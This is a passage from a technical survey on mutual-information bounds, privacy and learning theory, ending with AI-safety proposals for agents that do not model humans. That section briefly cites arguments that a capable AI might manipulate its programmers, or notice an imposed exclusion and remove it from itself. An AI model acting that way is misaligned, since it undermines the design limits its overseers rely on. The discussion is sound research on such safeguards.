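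SZK probably contains no NP-hard problems, so approximating the entropy of a circuit to within 1 bit is probably not NP-hard. Measuring the entropy exactly is NP-hard. A circuit can evaluate a logical formula on a random input and output the result. Its entropy is zero exactly when the formula is always true or always false, and trying one input rules out one of these two cases. A test for zero entropy would therefore decide whether the formula can be made true.

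An outsider who can't measure a program's entropy might still accept a proof from its developer that the entropy is low, which would limit the information the program carries. An interactive proof always exists when the entropy is below k − 1, because comparing the program with a circuit that outputs k fair coin flips is an instance of the entropy difference problem. It is not known whether a single message is always enough, and Goldreich and colleagues showed that this question is equivalent to whether SZK and NISZK are the same class. In general, the prover may need unlimited computing power, so a developer may be unable to produce the proof even though it exists.

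### What samples can certify

Sometimes a checker can only observe pairs of inputs and outputs. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered methods that take N samples and report a lower bound on I(X;T) that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They proved that for N ≥ 50, the reported bound is, with a probability of at least 96%, no more than

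$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats},\quad\text{or about}\quad 2\log_2 N+7.2\ \text{bits}.$$

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. With a million samples, one can rarely certify that a function carries more than 47 bits, even if it actually carries thousands. Certifying 100 bits would take about 9 × 10¹³ samples.

Suppose T is a copy of a random 1,000-bit string X. A sample of a million strings will then contain no repeats. Now suppose X always comes from a hidden list of 10¹⁴ strings, chosen at random beforehand. T then carries only 46.5 bits, but a sample of a million strings has only about a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat. Without a repeat, nothing in the sample distinguishes the two cases, so a cautious method can't report more than 46.5 bits in either case.

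The theorem contradicts a published guarantee for MINE, a method by Belghazi and colleagues that trains a neural network to find a high lower bound. McAllester and Stratos traced the contradiction to a misapplied inequality in the earlier proof. Methods without guarantees may still give good estimates, and someone who can assume more about the distribution can get much stronger certificates.

### Upper bounds from samples

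A lower bound can show that a function reveals too much, but showing that it reveals little requires an upper bound. Rare events are the main difficulty in finding one. Suppose a program outputs 0 except on one input in a million, when it outputs a full copy of the input. A million test runs have a 37% chance of missing the exception. If inputs are a billion random bits long, the program still reveals about 1,000 bits on average. Longer inputs raise this average without limit, so no method can certify a finite upper bound from samples alone if the length of the output is unlimited.

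For a deterministic function, compression gives a usable upper bound on H(T) if the code's maximum length is limited, because any code needs at least H(T) bits on average to describe T. Suppose the outputs are 1,000 bits long and the code uses at most 1,001 bits for each. If it averages 20 bits on a million fresh samples, then H(T) is at most 21.5 bits with 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The checker must choose the code before seeing these samples, and the samples must come from the distribution of inputs the function will receive in use. McAllester and Stratos point out that their limits on lower bounds do not apply to such upper bounds.

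However, a failure to compress the outputs does not prove that they have high entropy. A program may stretch a random 128-bit key into 1,000 bits that look random. The entropy of its output is at most 128 bits, but no known compressor could detect this from the outputs.

The method extends to random encoders whose probabilities p(t|x) are known. In the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the best auxiliary distribution q was the true distribution of the answers, so any other choice overestimates the information:

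$$I(X;T)\le\sum_{x,t}p(x)\,p(t|x)\log_2\frac{p(t|x)}{q(t)}.$$

If p(t|x) is also unknown, one can estimate H(T) and H(T|X) separately by compression and subtract the second from the first. McAllester and Stratos recommend this for estimating large mutual information in practice, but the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both estimates may be too high.

For the information bottleneck, the usual practice is to count how often each combination of X and Y occurs in a sample and treat the frequencies as the true probabilities. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck*, bounded the resulting error in both directions. Let the encoder be fixed in advance, with |T| possible outputs, and let m be the number of samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of I(X;T) is wrong by at most

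$$\frac{\bigl(|T|\ln m+\ln|T|\bigr)\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)}}{\sqrt{2m}}+\frac{|T|-1}{m}\ \text{nats}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so it holds even if that number is infinite. For ten outputs, a million samples and 99% confidence, the error is at most 0.35 bits. The corresponding limit for I(Y;T) is about 1.1 bits, as long as the number of labels is small compared with the sample. With 1,000 outputs, the error bound rises to 34 bits, which is useless because a function with 1,000 outputs can't carry more than 10 bits.

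The guarantee changes if the same sample was used to choose the encoder. For this case, Shamir and colleagues prove a second bound that holds for all encoders at once. It is tight for encoders whose output depends only weakly on the input, but in the worst case it is small only if the sample is large compared with |T| times the number of possible inputs. Measuring the finished encoder on fresh samples avoids this problem.

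### Why the information in a neural network is often infinite

An ordinary neural network is a deterministic function, and theorists usually treat its inputs and outputs as continuous. McAllester and Stratos explain that the mutual information between continuous variables is the highest value obtainable by dividing the ranges of both into bins. If an output T has a continuous distribution, we can divide its range into k equally likely bins for any k. The input X determines the bin, so T carries at least log₂ k bits about X. Since k can be as large as we like, the mutual information I(X;T) is infinite.

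This is true even of a network that seems to discard almost everything. If X is a random number between 0 and 1, then T = X/1000 lies between 0 and 0.001 but still determines every digit of X. If a network reduces an image to a single continuous score, that score also has infinite mutual information with the image, although no one could reconstruct the image from it.

Treating a finite dataset as the whole distribution makes I(X;T) finite but uninformative. If a network produces a different output for each of 50,000 equally likely images, I(X;T) is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, whether or not the network has been trained.

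Researchers can get other values by sorting the outputs into bins before measuring, but the result then depends on the bins. For T = X/1000, bins of width 0.001 give 0 bits, bins of width 0.0001 give 3.3 bits and bins of width 0.000001 give 10 bits. These figures describe the binned output, so they limit what an observer learns only if the network rounds its output before releasing it.

### Limits that need no measurement

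Rounding is one of two simple ways to guarantee an upper bound by design. If T has at most M possible values, then

$$I(X;T)\le H(T)\le\log_2 M,$$

for every distribution of inputs and every function, including a program too complicated to analyse. An output of 8 bits carries at most 8 bits about the input, and ten such outputs carry at most 80. The count has to include everything an observer can see, such as the time the program takes to answer.

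The other way is to add noise. Suppose a network computes a number f(X) between −A and A and releases T = f(X) + Z, where Z is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Choosing a Gaussian q with variance σ² + A² in the upper bound for random encoders gives

$$I(X;T)\le\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{A^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With A = 1 and σ = 0.1, the output carries at most 3.33 bits, however complicated the network is. For a vector with independent noise in each coordinate, the limit is the sum of the coordinates' limits. If the whole vector has length at most A, choosing a q with variance σ² in every coordinate gives a better bound, under which T carries at most A²/(2σ² ln 2) bits regardless of the number of coordinates. When A = σ, this is 0.72 bits.

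The noise must stay hidden, like the coin in the section on random answers, so a random number generator with a known starting value gives no protection. If the network answers several times about the same input with fresh noise, the total information is at most the number of answers times the limit for one answer.

Both constraints can also be applied to a single layer inside a network. If every path from input to output passes through a layer with M possible states, or through a layer with bounded values and noise, nothing computed afterwards can carry more information about the input than that layer does. A checker then only has to verify that layer's design and can ignore the millions of learned parameters around it.

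These limits may be far above the true value. For example, a yes-or-no output that is almost always "no" carries much less than the 1 bit that the count allows. But capping the number of possible outputs at M also guarantees that seeing the output multiplies an observer's chance of guessing the input by at most M. After seeing an 8-bit output, an observer has at most a 2⁻¹²⁰ chance of guessing a random 128-bit key. A limit on mutual information doesn't give this guarantee, because mutual information is an average. A random encoder that outputs a 1,000-bit key in full one time in a thousand, and a blank otherwise, reveals only 1 bit on average.

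## What does restricting information cost a learner?

A learning algorithm A is also an encoder that maps a training set S of n examples to a model A(S). If the examples are medical records or private messages, we want to limit I(S;A(S)), the information that the model reveals about its training data. Such a limit can make the learner less accurate, even with unlimited computation. In other cases, an accurate model that satisfies the limit exists, but no efficient algorithm can find it.

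### Why low information prevents overfitting

A model overfits if it makes far fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data from the same source. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that a learner with small I(S;A(S)) cannot overfit much on average. For error rates, their bound is

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true error}-\text{training error}]\,\bigr|\le\sqrt{\frac{I(S;A(S))}{2n}},$$

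with the information in nats. If a model reveals 100 bits (69 nats) about 10,000 examples, the average gap is at most 5.9 percentage points. At 1,000 bits the limit is 18.6 points. At one bit per example it is 59 points for every n, which is almost useless.

The bound holds because, on average, the model's error rate on S can differ from its true error rate only if the model depends on S, and I(S;A(S)) measures that dependence. On a second training set from the same source that the algorithm never used, the model's error rate would equal its true error rate on average.

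*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) bounds the probability of a large gap between training error and true error. If a learner reveals 10 bits about 10,000 examples, the gap exceeds five percentage points with probability below 23%. For a model that ignores the data, a standard inequality bounds this probability at about 4 × 10⁻²². A much stronger guarantee for learners that reveal few bits is impossible, because mutual information is an average and a rare failure adds little to it. The paper gives an example of a learner that reveals only a constant number of bits about n examples but has a gap of at least 50 percentage points with probability at least 1/n.

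Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, bounded the error using the information the model carries about each example instead of the whole training set. If the model is the average of n independent Gaussian measurements, its information about the whole training set, I(S;A(S)), is infinite because the average is an exact function of continuous data, but it carries only about 1/(2n) nats about any one measurement.

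Xu and Raginsky also considered the learner that minimises its average training error plus a penalty proportional to I(S;A(S)). This is a rate-distortion problem in which the training set is the input, the model is the output and the training error is the distortion. The problem is therefore convex, and limiting I(S;A(S)) does not by itself make the search over an explicit table NP-hard. But the table would need a row for every possible training set, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows for 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, and the learner does not know the probabilities of those training sets.

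### Learning a threshold

Even a very simple learning task can rule out a fixed limit on information. Suppose inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N, and the correct label is 1 for every number from some unknown threshold upwards and 0 below it. Bassily and colleagues studied learners that always output a threshold and make no mistakes on the training data. For every such learner they found a distribution of examples for which

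$$I(S;A(S))=\Omega\!\left(\frac{\log\log N}{n^2}\right),$$

where Ω means "at least a constant times". *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removed the factor n².

The proof is easiest for a deterministic learner. It uses a table whose entry (i, j), for i < j, is the learner's output when i is the largest example with label 0 and j is the smallest with label 1. Copying each entry (i, j) to (j, i) and writing i at (i, i) completes the table. Every row then has the same entries as the matching column, and the entry at (i, j) always lies between i and j. Suppose the part of the table where both indices are in the lower half of the numbers has a row r with k different entries, and the part where both are in the upper half has a column c with k different entries. If the entry at (r, c) is in the upper half of the numbers, it is a new value for row r. Otherwise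 it is a new value for column c. Each doubling of N therefore adds a value, and some row of the completed table has more than log₂ N different entries. At least ½ log₂ N of them lie on the same side of the diagonal, so the learner's original outputs include a row or column with that many different values. If the examples come from that row or column, the output identifies one of at least ½ log₂ N possibilities, which takes about log log N bits.

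For 64-bit numbers, log₂ log₂ N is only 6, so the bound is small in practice. But it grows without limit as N does, so no fixed number of bits is enough for every N. The theorem leaves open whether learners that make some training mistakes, or output something other than a threshold, could reveal fewer bits. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) write in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that a result by Livni and Moran implies every sufficiently accurate learner must reveal at least a constant times log log log N bits. If the learner knows the distribution of the inputs in advance, it needs to reveal only O(log n) bits, which does not grow with N.

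### When accurate models must memorise irrelevant details

Brown and colleagues found tasks where restricting information hurts the learner much more. In one task, the data come from n equally common groups, and the learner gets n examples in total. About 37% of the groups then appear exactly once in the training set. The same share of new data comes from these groups, so a learner that ignores them loses a lot of accuracy.

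Each example is a list of yes-or-no features. Each group fixes the values of a few features, and the rest are random. The task is to tell which group a new example belongs to. Suppose there are 10,000 features and each group fixes 400 of them. Two members of the same group agree on about 5,200 features, while two unrelated examples agree on about 5,000, give or take 50. A model that stores the whole training example can tell these cases apart. If it stores only 1,000 features, the counts are about 520 and 500, give or take 16, so it makes many mistakes. Ideally, the model would store only the 400 fixed features, but a single example does not show which ones they are.

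Brown and colleagues proved that every learner close to the best possible accuracy for its sample size must satisfy

$$I(S;A(S)\mid P)=\Omega(nd),$$

where P is the true distribution of the data. The condition on P means that the count excludes everything the model reveals about the groups in general. What remains is information about particular examples, and it amounts to a constant fraction of the whole training set. Someone who already knew P could write down an accurate model whose length grows only with the logarithm of d.

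The theorem does not show that an attacker can extract the details efficiently, but Brown and colleagues did so in experiments. They trained logistic regression and neural networks on artificial data of this kind, then queried the trained models. On average, they recovered over 97% of the bits of examples that were the only ones in their group. The proof assumes that the groups are independent of one another, which is a simplification for language or images.

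Restricting information harms a learner less when it has more data. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied the simpler problem of recognising members of a single group from n examples of it. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Group | Necessary memorisation | Range of n |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud in d dimensions | d/n bits | up to √d |
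| Yes-or-no features that each lean slightly one way | d/n bits | up to √d |
| A few fixed features, the rest random | d/4ⁿ bits | up to about log d |

Simple algorithms come close to each of these limits. In the last row, each further example rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant features, because a feature that varies within the group is not fixed. The fixed features are then easier to identify, so the model can also halve the share of candidates it stores. Each further example therefore divides the necessary memorisation by four.

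The proof compares the model with a new member of the group. An accurate model must carry at least a constant amount of information about that new member, and it can get this information only through the training examples. In the Gaussian case with one training example, the correlation between two members is about 1/√d in each coordinate. At most a fraction 1/d of the model's information about the training example, the square of this correlation, is also information about the new member. The model must therefore carry about d bits about the training example to have one bit about the new member.

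### Convex optimisation

In stochastic convex optimisation, the learner chooses a vector of parameters to minimise an average loss that is a convex function of them. Livni showed in 2023 that I(S;A(S)) must grow with the number of parameters even in this mathematically simple setting. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) point out in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that this growth could occur even if the model memorised only one long example.

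They therefore used conditional mutual information, a measure from *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), by Steinke and Zakynthinou. Given n pairs of examples, a coin flip for each pair decides which of the two goes into the training set. The measure is how much someone who can see all the pairs learns about the coin flips from the model. Each training example contributes at most one bit, however long it is.

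Under this measure, thresholds are no longer a problem. A learner can output the smallest training example with label 1. This output depends on a single example, and a theorem by Steinke and Zakynthinou limits the learner's conditional information to log₂(2n) bits. For 10,000 examples, the limit is 14.3 bits for any N.

Convex optimisation still requires a lot of information. Attias and colleagues proved that if a learner's loss is always within ε of the minimum, its conditional information must be Ω(1/ε²) for some distribution. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least at a fixed rate, the bound is Ω(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, the first bound is on the order of 10,000 bits. The theorem requires more than about n² log n parameters, where n is the number of examples, so 10,000 examples would require roughly a billion parameters.

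In the hard problem, the best parameters point in the direction of the data's unknown mean. With so many dimensions and so few examples, parameters that point even roughly in that direction must line up noticeably with individual training examples. Attias and colleagues designed an efficient test that uses this alignment to identify Ω(1/ε²) of the training examples while rarely flagging an example the learner never saw. A learner that uses no more data than necessary therefore memorises a constant fraction of its training set.

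Both bounds are tight. A learner with a million examples can pick about 1/ε² of them at random and ignore the rest, so it reveals nothing about most of its data. The bounds also show that low information is sufficient but not necessary for good generalisation. For every learner that uses the smallest possible number of examples, some distribution makes the conditional version of Xu and Raginsky's bound useless, even though the learner's loss is almost the lowest possible.

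The results on thresholds, memorisation and convex optimisation do not assume that any computation is hard. They apply even to learners with unlimited computing power, so the algorithms of autumn 2026 cannot affect them.

### Differential privacy as a limit on information

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence an algorithm's output. An algorithm is α-differentially private if replacing any single example changes the probability of every possible outcome by a factor of at most e^α. For example, a hospital could publish the number of patients with a disease after adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 10. This is differentially private with α = 0.1, and the published number is within 30 of the true count 95% of the time.

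The definition implies a limit on I(S;A(S)). Replacing all n examples one by one changes the probability of an outcome by at most e^{αn}, a consequence that Bun, Cohen and Desai (2024), in *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning*, call group privacy. No outcome can then be more than e^{αn} times as likely for one training set as it is on average, so

$$I(S;A(S))\le\alpha n\ \text{nats}.$$

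If the examples are independent, a standard calculation gives a much smaller limit of α²n/2 nats, because an observer who knows all the other examples learns at most α²/2 nats about the remaining one. For 10,000 examples and α = 0.1, this reduces the limit from 1,443 bits to 72. Xu and Raginsky's bound then implies that the average gap between true and training error is at most α/2, or five percentage points.

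At α = 0.1, the second limit allows 0.007 bits per example, while the tasks of Brown and colleagues require a constant fraction of d bits per example. A private learner therefore cannot come close to the best accuracy on those tasks with the same data. To do so, it would have to memorise the examples that are alone in their group, which Brown and colleagues note are the most likely to be sensitive.

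Approximate differential privacy relaxes the definition by letting each probability exceed its limit by a small amount β. This can remove the limit on how much information an algorithm reveals. For example, an algorithm that publishes its entire training set with probability one in a million, and nothing otherwise, satisfies the relaxed definition with β = 10⁻⁶. If the set holds ten billion random bits, the algorithm reveals 10,000 bits on average.

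Low information does not imply privacy either. A point function is 1 for one input and 0 for all others. Bassily and colleagues gave a learner for point functions that reveals at most 2 bits, whatever the number of possible inputs. But a learner that satisfies the strict definition of privacy and always outputs a point function needs more and more examples as the number of possible inputs grows.

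### A class that is easy to learn, but not privately

A learner with unlimited computing time can privately learn any finite class of functions from a number of examples proportional only to the logarithm of the number of functions, but the general method takes time proportional to the number of functions. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues asked whether an efficient private learner exists whenever an efficient ordinary learner does. The question was natural because the two main techniques for efficient learning, statistical queries and Gaussian elimination, both have efficient private versions.

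*Order-Revealing Encryption and the Hardness of Private Learning* (Bun and Zhandry, 2015) showed that the answer is no if a certain kind of encryption exists. The paper again used thresholds, but encrypted the numbers with a scheme that lets anyone compare two encrypted numbers and hides everything else from efficient algorithms. An ordinary learner outputs the smallest encrypted example with label 1 and classifies new inputs by comparing them with it. The learner never decrypts anything, but its model contains one training example in full.

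Bun, Cohen and Desai give a simplified proof that no efficient private learner can succeed:

1. Give the learner n random encrypted numbers, with labels that change from 0 to 1 at the middle of the range.
2. An accurate model mostly answers 0 for new numbers below the middle and 1 for those above it. Somewhere along the sorted examples, its average answer must therefore rise by at least about 1/n from one side of an example x to the other.
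3. Privacy means that a noticeable rise remains even if the learner never sees x.
4. Without x, comparisons with the training examples give the same results on both sides of the gap that x leaves. The model must then have extracted something other than order from the encrypted numbers, which breaks the encryption.

The theorem covers approximate differential privacy and models of any form, but it does not show that limiting I(S;A(S)) makes learning hard. The ordinary learner's model is little more than one encrypted example, so it reveals at most about that example's length in information, regardless of the training set's size. This bound is an inference from the construction, not a theorem in the paper. A learner can sometimes publish one person's data in full and still meet a limit on average information, but doing so would violate differential privacy.

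### Private learning and online learning

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, possibly in an order chosen by an adversary, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. Earlier work showed that a class is learnable under approximate differential privacy exactly when some online learner makes a limited number of mistakes on it. If the best online learner makes at most d mistakes, a private learner needs at most about d⁶ examples.

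This equivalence ignores running time. *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (Bun, 2020) gives a class with an efficient private learner but no efficient online learner. The class uses a long sequence of labeled strings. From any string, it is easy to compute all the later strings and their labels, but hard to compute the earlier ones. A private learner looks for a string near the start of its sample and releases it only if enough earlier examples lead to it, so that no single example determines the result. The released string is enough to predict the labels of all later strings. An online learner fails if the adversary presents the sequence backwards, because each new label is then practically unpredictable.

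Bun, Cohen and Desai found a class with the opposite property. They changed the encryption of Bun and Zhandry's thresholds so that it also reveals limited comparisons of distances. An online learner can use these comparisons to do a form of binary search, but they are not enough to make efficient private learning possible. So neither kind of efficient learner can always be turned into the other.

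Requiring the online learner itself to be private also causes mistakes that more computation cannot prevent. *The Limits of Differential Privacy in Online Learning* (2024) proves that such a learner makes at least a constant times log T mistakes over T rounds, unless the class contains only one function or two opposite ones. A non-private learner for thresholds on 64-bit numbers makes at most 64 mistakes, however many rounds there are.

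### Do the cryptographic assumptions still stand?

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Bun: private but not online | one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert |
| Bun and Zhandry: ordinary but not private | order-revealing encryption that compares even malformed ciphertexts consistently |
| Bun, Cohen and Desai: online but not private | functional encryption, non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs, and a problem solvable in exponential time that has no small circuits |

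The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict any of these assumptions. They require that no polynomial-time attack succeeds, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT take far longer than polynomial time. Those algorithms also don't help to find a secret key. Translating a cipher into 3-SAT adds roughly one variable per logic gate, and a cipher normally has many more gates than key bits, so trying every key is still faster.

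A separate challenge concerned lattice problems, one of the main candidates for building one-way functions that resist quantum computers. In August 2026 Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem against the approach. According to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), Simon revised the draft in October, but their theorem still held and the status of the lattice assumptions had not changed.

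The proofs of all three separations assume that one-way functions exist. This requires P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP alone is not known to be sufficient.

### Memory during learning

A limit on the information in the finished model does not limit what the learner stores while it works. In parity learning, the task is to find a secret string of d bits. Each example is a random d-bit string and one more bit, which shows whether the random string and the secret both have a 1 at an odd number of positions. The finished model is the secret string, so it reveals nothing about the examples beyond the secret.

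Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the secret from about d + 1 examples with (d + 1)² bits of memory (*Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces*, 2017). *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves that any learner with less than d²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples. For d = 1,000, Gaussian elimination uses about 125 kilobytes, and the theorem applies to every learner with less than 5 kilobytes.

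Reading the data again may not help much. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) cites a theorem by Garg, Raz and Tal for learners that go through the same examples twice. If the learners' memory grows more slowly than d^1.5, they still need at least 2 to a power proportional to √d examples.

Raz's theorem is about memory and examples, not computing steps, so it would hold even if P = NP. Raz used it to design an encryption scheme whose security proof assumes only that the attacker's memory is limited. With a key of a million bits, the scheme is secure against any attacker with less than 5 gigabytes of memory, even after an exponential number of uses.

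## Which information-restricted learners can be built with a proof?

The limits in the previous section concern what a model reveals about its training set. AI safety researchers have also proposed agents that carry little or no information about one part of the world, such as human minds. It is easy to prove a cap on an agent's total information, but much harder to prove that the agent carries only what its task requires, or that it carries nothing about the forbidden part.

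### Agents that do not model part of the world

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical AI that does not model some part of physical or mathematical reality and prefers not to. A weaker version may model that part, but only crudely. One example is the behaviorist genie, an AI that understands objects and technology but may model minds only in a few approved ways. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, such an AI might be less able to manipulate its programmers or improve its own design. It might also avoid "mindcrime", the mistreatment of simulated people detailed enough to be conscious.

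Arbital outlines two kinds of design. The first is an AI that may modify itself and detects when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds. This requires a reliable test for whether the AI is modelling a human, even indirectly through something people have affected. The second is an AI that uses known algorithms, cannot improve itself, and needs its supervisors' approval for each new subject. If it tried to open a new area of human modelling every second, the supervisors would have to check 86,400 requests a day.

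Scott Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar made a related proposal in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They argued for more work on AI systems that have little mutual information with human preferences and judgement. Suppose an AI designs a transit system and human experts approve the design. Their approval is better evidence of quality if the AI had no model of what experts approve of. Garrabrant and Kumar also acknowledged that information about people is hard to keep out, since even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

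The same difficulty affects any exclusion, because most facts are connected to many others. *Epistemic exclusion* describes an AI meant to predict everything except the contents of a basement. To predict the rest of the world well, it might build something that is not officially a model of the basement but does the same job. The privacy funnel's lower limit on leaks puts a number on this. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 bits about the rest of the house, but someone who already knew the basement's contents would need only 990. The agent then carries at least 10 bits about the basement, even if it has never seen it.

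Some critics doubt that exclusions are worth pursuing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on Arbital that few developers would accept such a large loss of usefulness, and that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, something deeper would be wrong with it. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a capable AI would notice the gap in its own thinking, suspect that an enemy had put it there, and remove it. That argument rests on a single imagined scenario, but a proof does need to cover the agent after it modifies itself, as well as the agent as built.

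Yudkowsky's entry also points out that a partial exclusion may be enough in practice. If the goal is to prevent manipulation, for example, the agent does not need to have zero information about people.

### How much an optimal policy must carry

For one class of agents, the minimum is known exactly. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with n states and m actions. Each action in each state has its own list of probabilities for the next state. The agent's goal is to maximise a reward that depends on the state, and its policy assigns one action to each state. There are mⁿ such policies. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, the optimal policy carries exactly

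$$I(X;\Pi)=n\log_2 m$$

bits about the environment, where X is the environment and Π is the policy that is optimal in it. The proof divides the space of environments into one region for each policy:

1. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. The difference in reward between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. It is not zero everywhere, because in some environments one policy leads to the best state more often than the other.
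2. Every policy is optimal in an equally large region. Take two policies and, in each state where they choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions. This turns every environment where the first policy is optimal into one where the second is optimal, without changing any volumes.
3. Learning the optimal policy therefore identifies one of mⁿ equally likely regions, which takes log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

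With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ policies, so the optimal one carries 200 bits. A full description of the environment takes far more, because it has 39,600 independent transition probabilities.

No design can use fewer than 200 bits of information and remain optimal in almost every environment. An optimal agent has only one acceptable policy in each environment, so neither searching for a less revealing policy nor choosing at random can lower this limit. Anything in the agent's internal state that determines the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, must carry at least as much information as the policy does. It may carry far more, since the theorem sets no upper limit on what the agent stores.

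Harwood and colleagues extend the result to every prior that stays the same when the actions in a state are relabelled. Without this symmetry, the floor can be lower. Suppose the designers already know which action is most likely to be optimal in each of the 100 states. If that action is optimal with probability 97% and each of the other three with probability 1%, independently across states, the optimal policy carries only about 24 bits.

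The theorem fixes the total amount of information but not its subject, which matters for exclusions. Under a symmetric prior, the policy reveals nothing about what the available actions can do, only which action has the effect that the optimal agent needs. Even someone who knew the four lists of probabilities in every state, but not which action each list belongs to, would consider all 2²⁰⁰ policies equally likely to be optimal. An optimal policy can therefore completely hide whether any action leads from state 7 to state 12, but it cannot hide which action is best in state 7. (This follows from the swapping argument but is not a theorem in the paper.)

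The theorem assumes that the agent sees the exact state, has no memory and never acts at random. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a policy must carry if its reward only needs to be within δ of the optimum. Counting wrong actions instead of lost reward gives an easier problem, which a standard rate-distortion formula solves. If the policy may choose a wrong action in 10 of the 100 states on average, the minimum falls from 200 bits to 137. But a wrong action may reduce the reward by almost nothing or by a great deal, so this does not answer the question about δ.

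### A cap, a near-minimum or an exact minimum

A designer might want to prove that an agent carries at most B bits, that it carries at most c bits more than necessary, or that it carries exactly the minimum.

The cap is the easiest to prove. Harwood and colleagues show that, for any prior, a choice among N policies carries at most log₂ N bits about the environment. If designers fix a list of 1,024 policies in advance, the agent's final policy carries at most 10 bits, whatever the learning algorithm. A narrow or noisy layer inside a network gives a similar cap, and differential privacy gives one for training data. But a cap guarantees neither performance nor secrecy. In the example with 200 bits, the chance that a list of 1,024 policies includes the optimal one is 2⁻¹⁹⁰. A policy capped at 10 bits can also still carry a forbidden yes-or-no fact, which takes at most one bit.

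When several actions are acceptable in each state, the greedy algorithm finds a policy that reveals close to the minimum amount of information about the state. The dual-fitting proof shows that this policy reveals at most 1.44 bits more than the best deterministic policy does. No fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller excess unless P = NP, and the greedy algorithm needs a full table of acceptable actions. For the information bottleneck with many labels, no efficient algorithm with a useful guarantee is known.

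The exact minimum can be found in special cases. When the answers are numbers with a tolerance, for example, dynamic programming finds the best encoder and an exchange argument proves it optimal. In most other cases, NP-hardness rules out a fast method that always succeeds. We may still be able to prove a particular solution optimal by finding a matching lower bound, as with the coupling of two three-entry lists in an earlier section. But some instances have no short proof of optimality unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

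An agent proven to carry the minimum information may still carry a lot. In the example above, the minimum for an optimal agent is 200 bits, so a designer who cannot accept more than 100 bits has to give up optimal performance, however good the search algorithm is.

### How errors add up

A guarantee of 1.44 bits may be enough for one component, but a large system may have many, each with its own error. The table shows the largest total excess when designers optimise the components separately.

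| Excess per component | 10 components | 1,000 components | 1,000,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 bits | 14.4 bits | 1,443 bits | 1.44 million bits |
| 0.01 bits | 0.1 bits | 10 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 0.000001 bits | 0.00001 bits | 0.001 bits | 1 bit |

The last row shows roughly the accuracy that Bruno and Vaccaro proved hard to achieve for an information bottleneck with 10,000 inputs. An error that small is harmless in one component, but such errors could add up to a whole bit in a system with a million components.

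The excess can accumulate. For 1,000 independent copies of the earlier example with six inputs and three answers, the greedy algorithm reveals 1,250 bits, while the best deterministic encoder reveals 1,000. If each component's choice among acceptable answers can be randomized, the minimum falls to 918 bits in total, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can get arbitrarily close to it.

These sums assume that the components' random choices are independent. Suppose one component outputs a coin flip, and another outputs a secret bit, reversed if the same coin lands heads. Each output alone reveals nothing about the secret, but the two together reveal it completely.

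Minimising the information in each component exactly may still not minimise it for the whole system. Suppose component i receives two fair bits, a_i and b, and may output either one. The bit b is the same for all 1,000 components, and one further component must output b. Either choice reveals exactly 1 bit, so both are optimal for a component on its own. But the system reveals 1,001 bits if the first 1,000 components all output a_i, and only 1 bit if they all output b. Optimising all the components together would avoid this waste, but the table for the joint problem has 2¹⁰⁰¹ rows, one for each combination of inputs.

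### Restrictions relative to a limited observer

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. A designer may only need to hide something from observers with limited power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for this purpose. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. Given an observation t, a rule f assigns probability f[t](y) to each possible value y of the secret. The observer's remaining uncertainty is

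$$H_V(Y|T)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[T](Y)\bigr],$$

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing T:

$$I_V(T\to Y)=H_V(Y)-H_V(Y|T),$$

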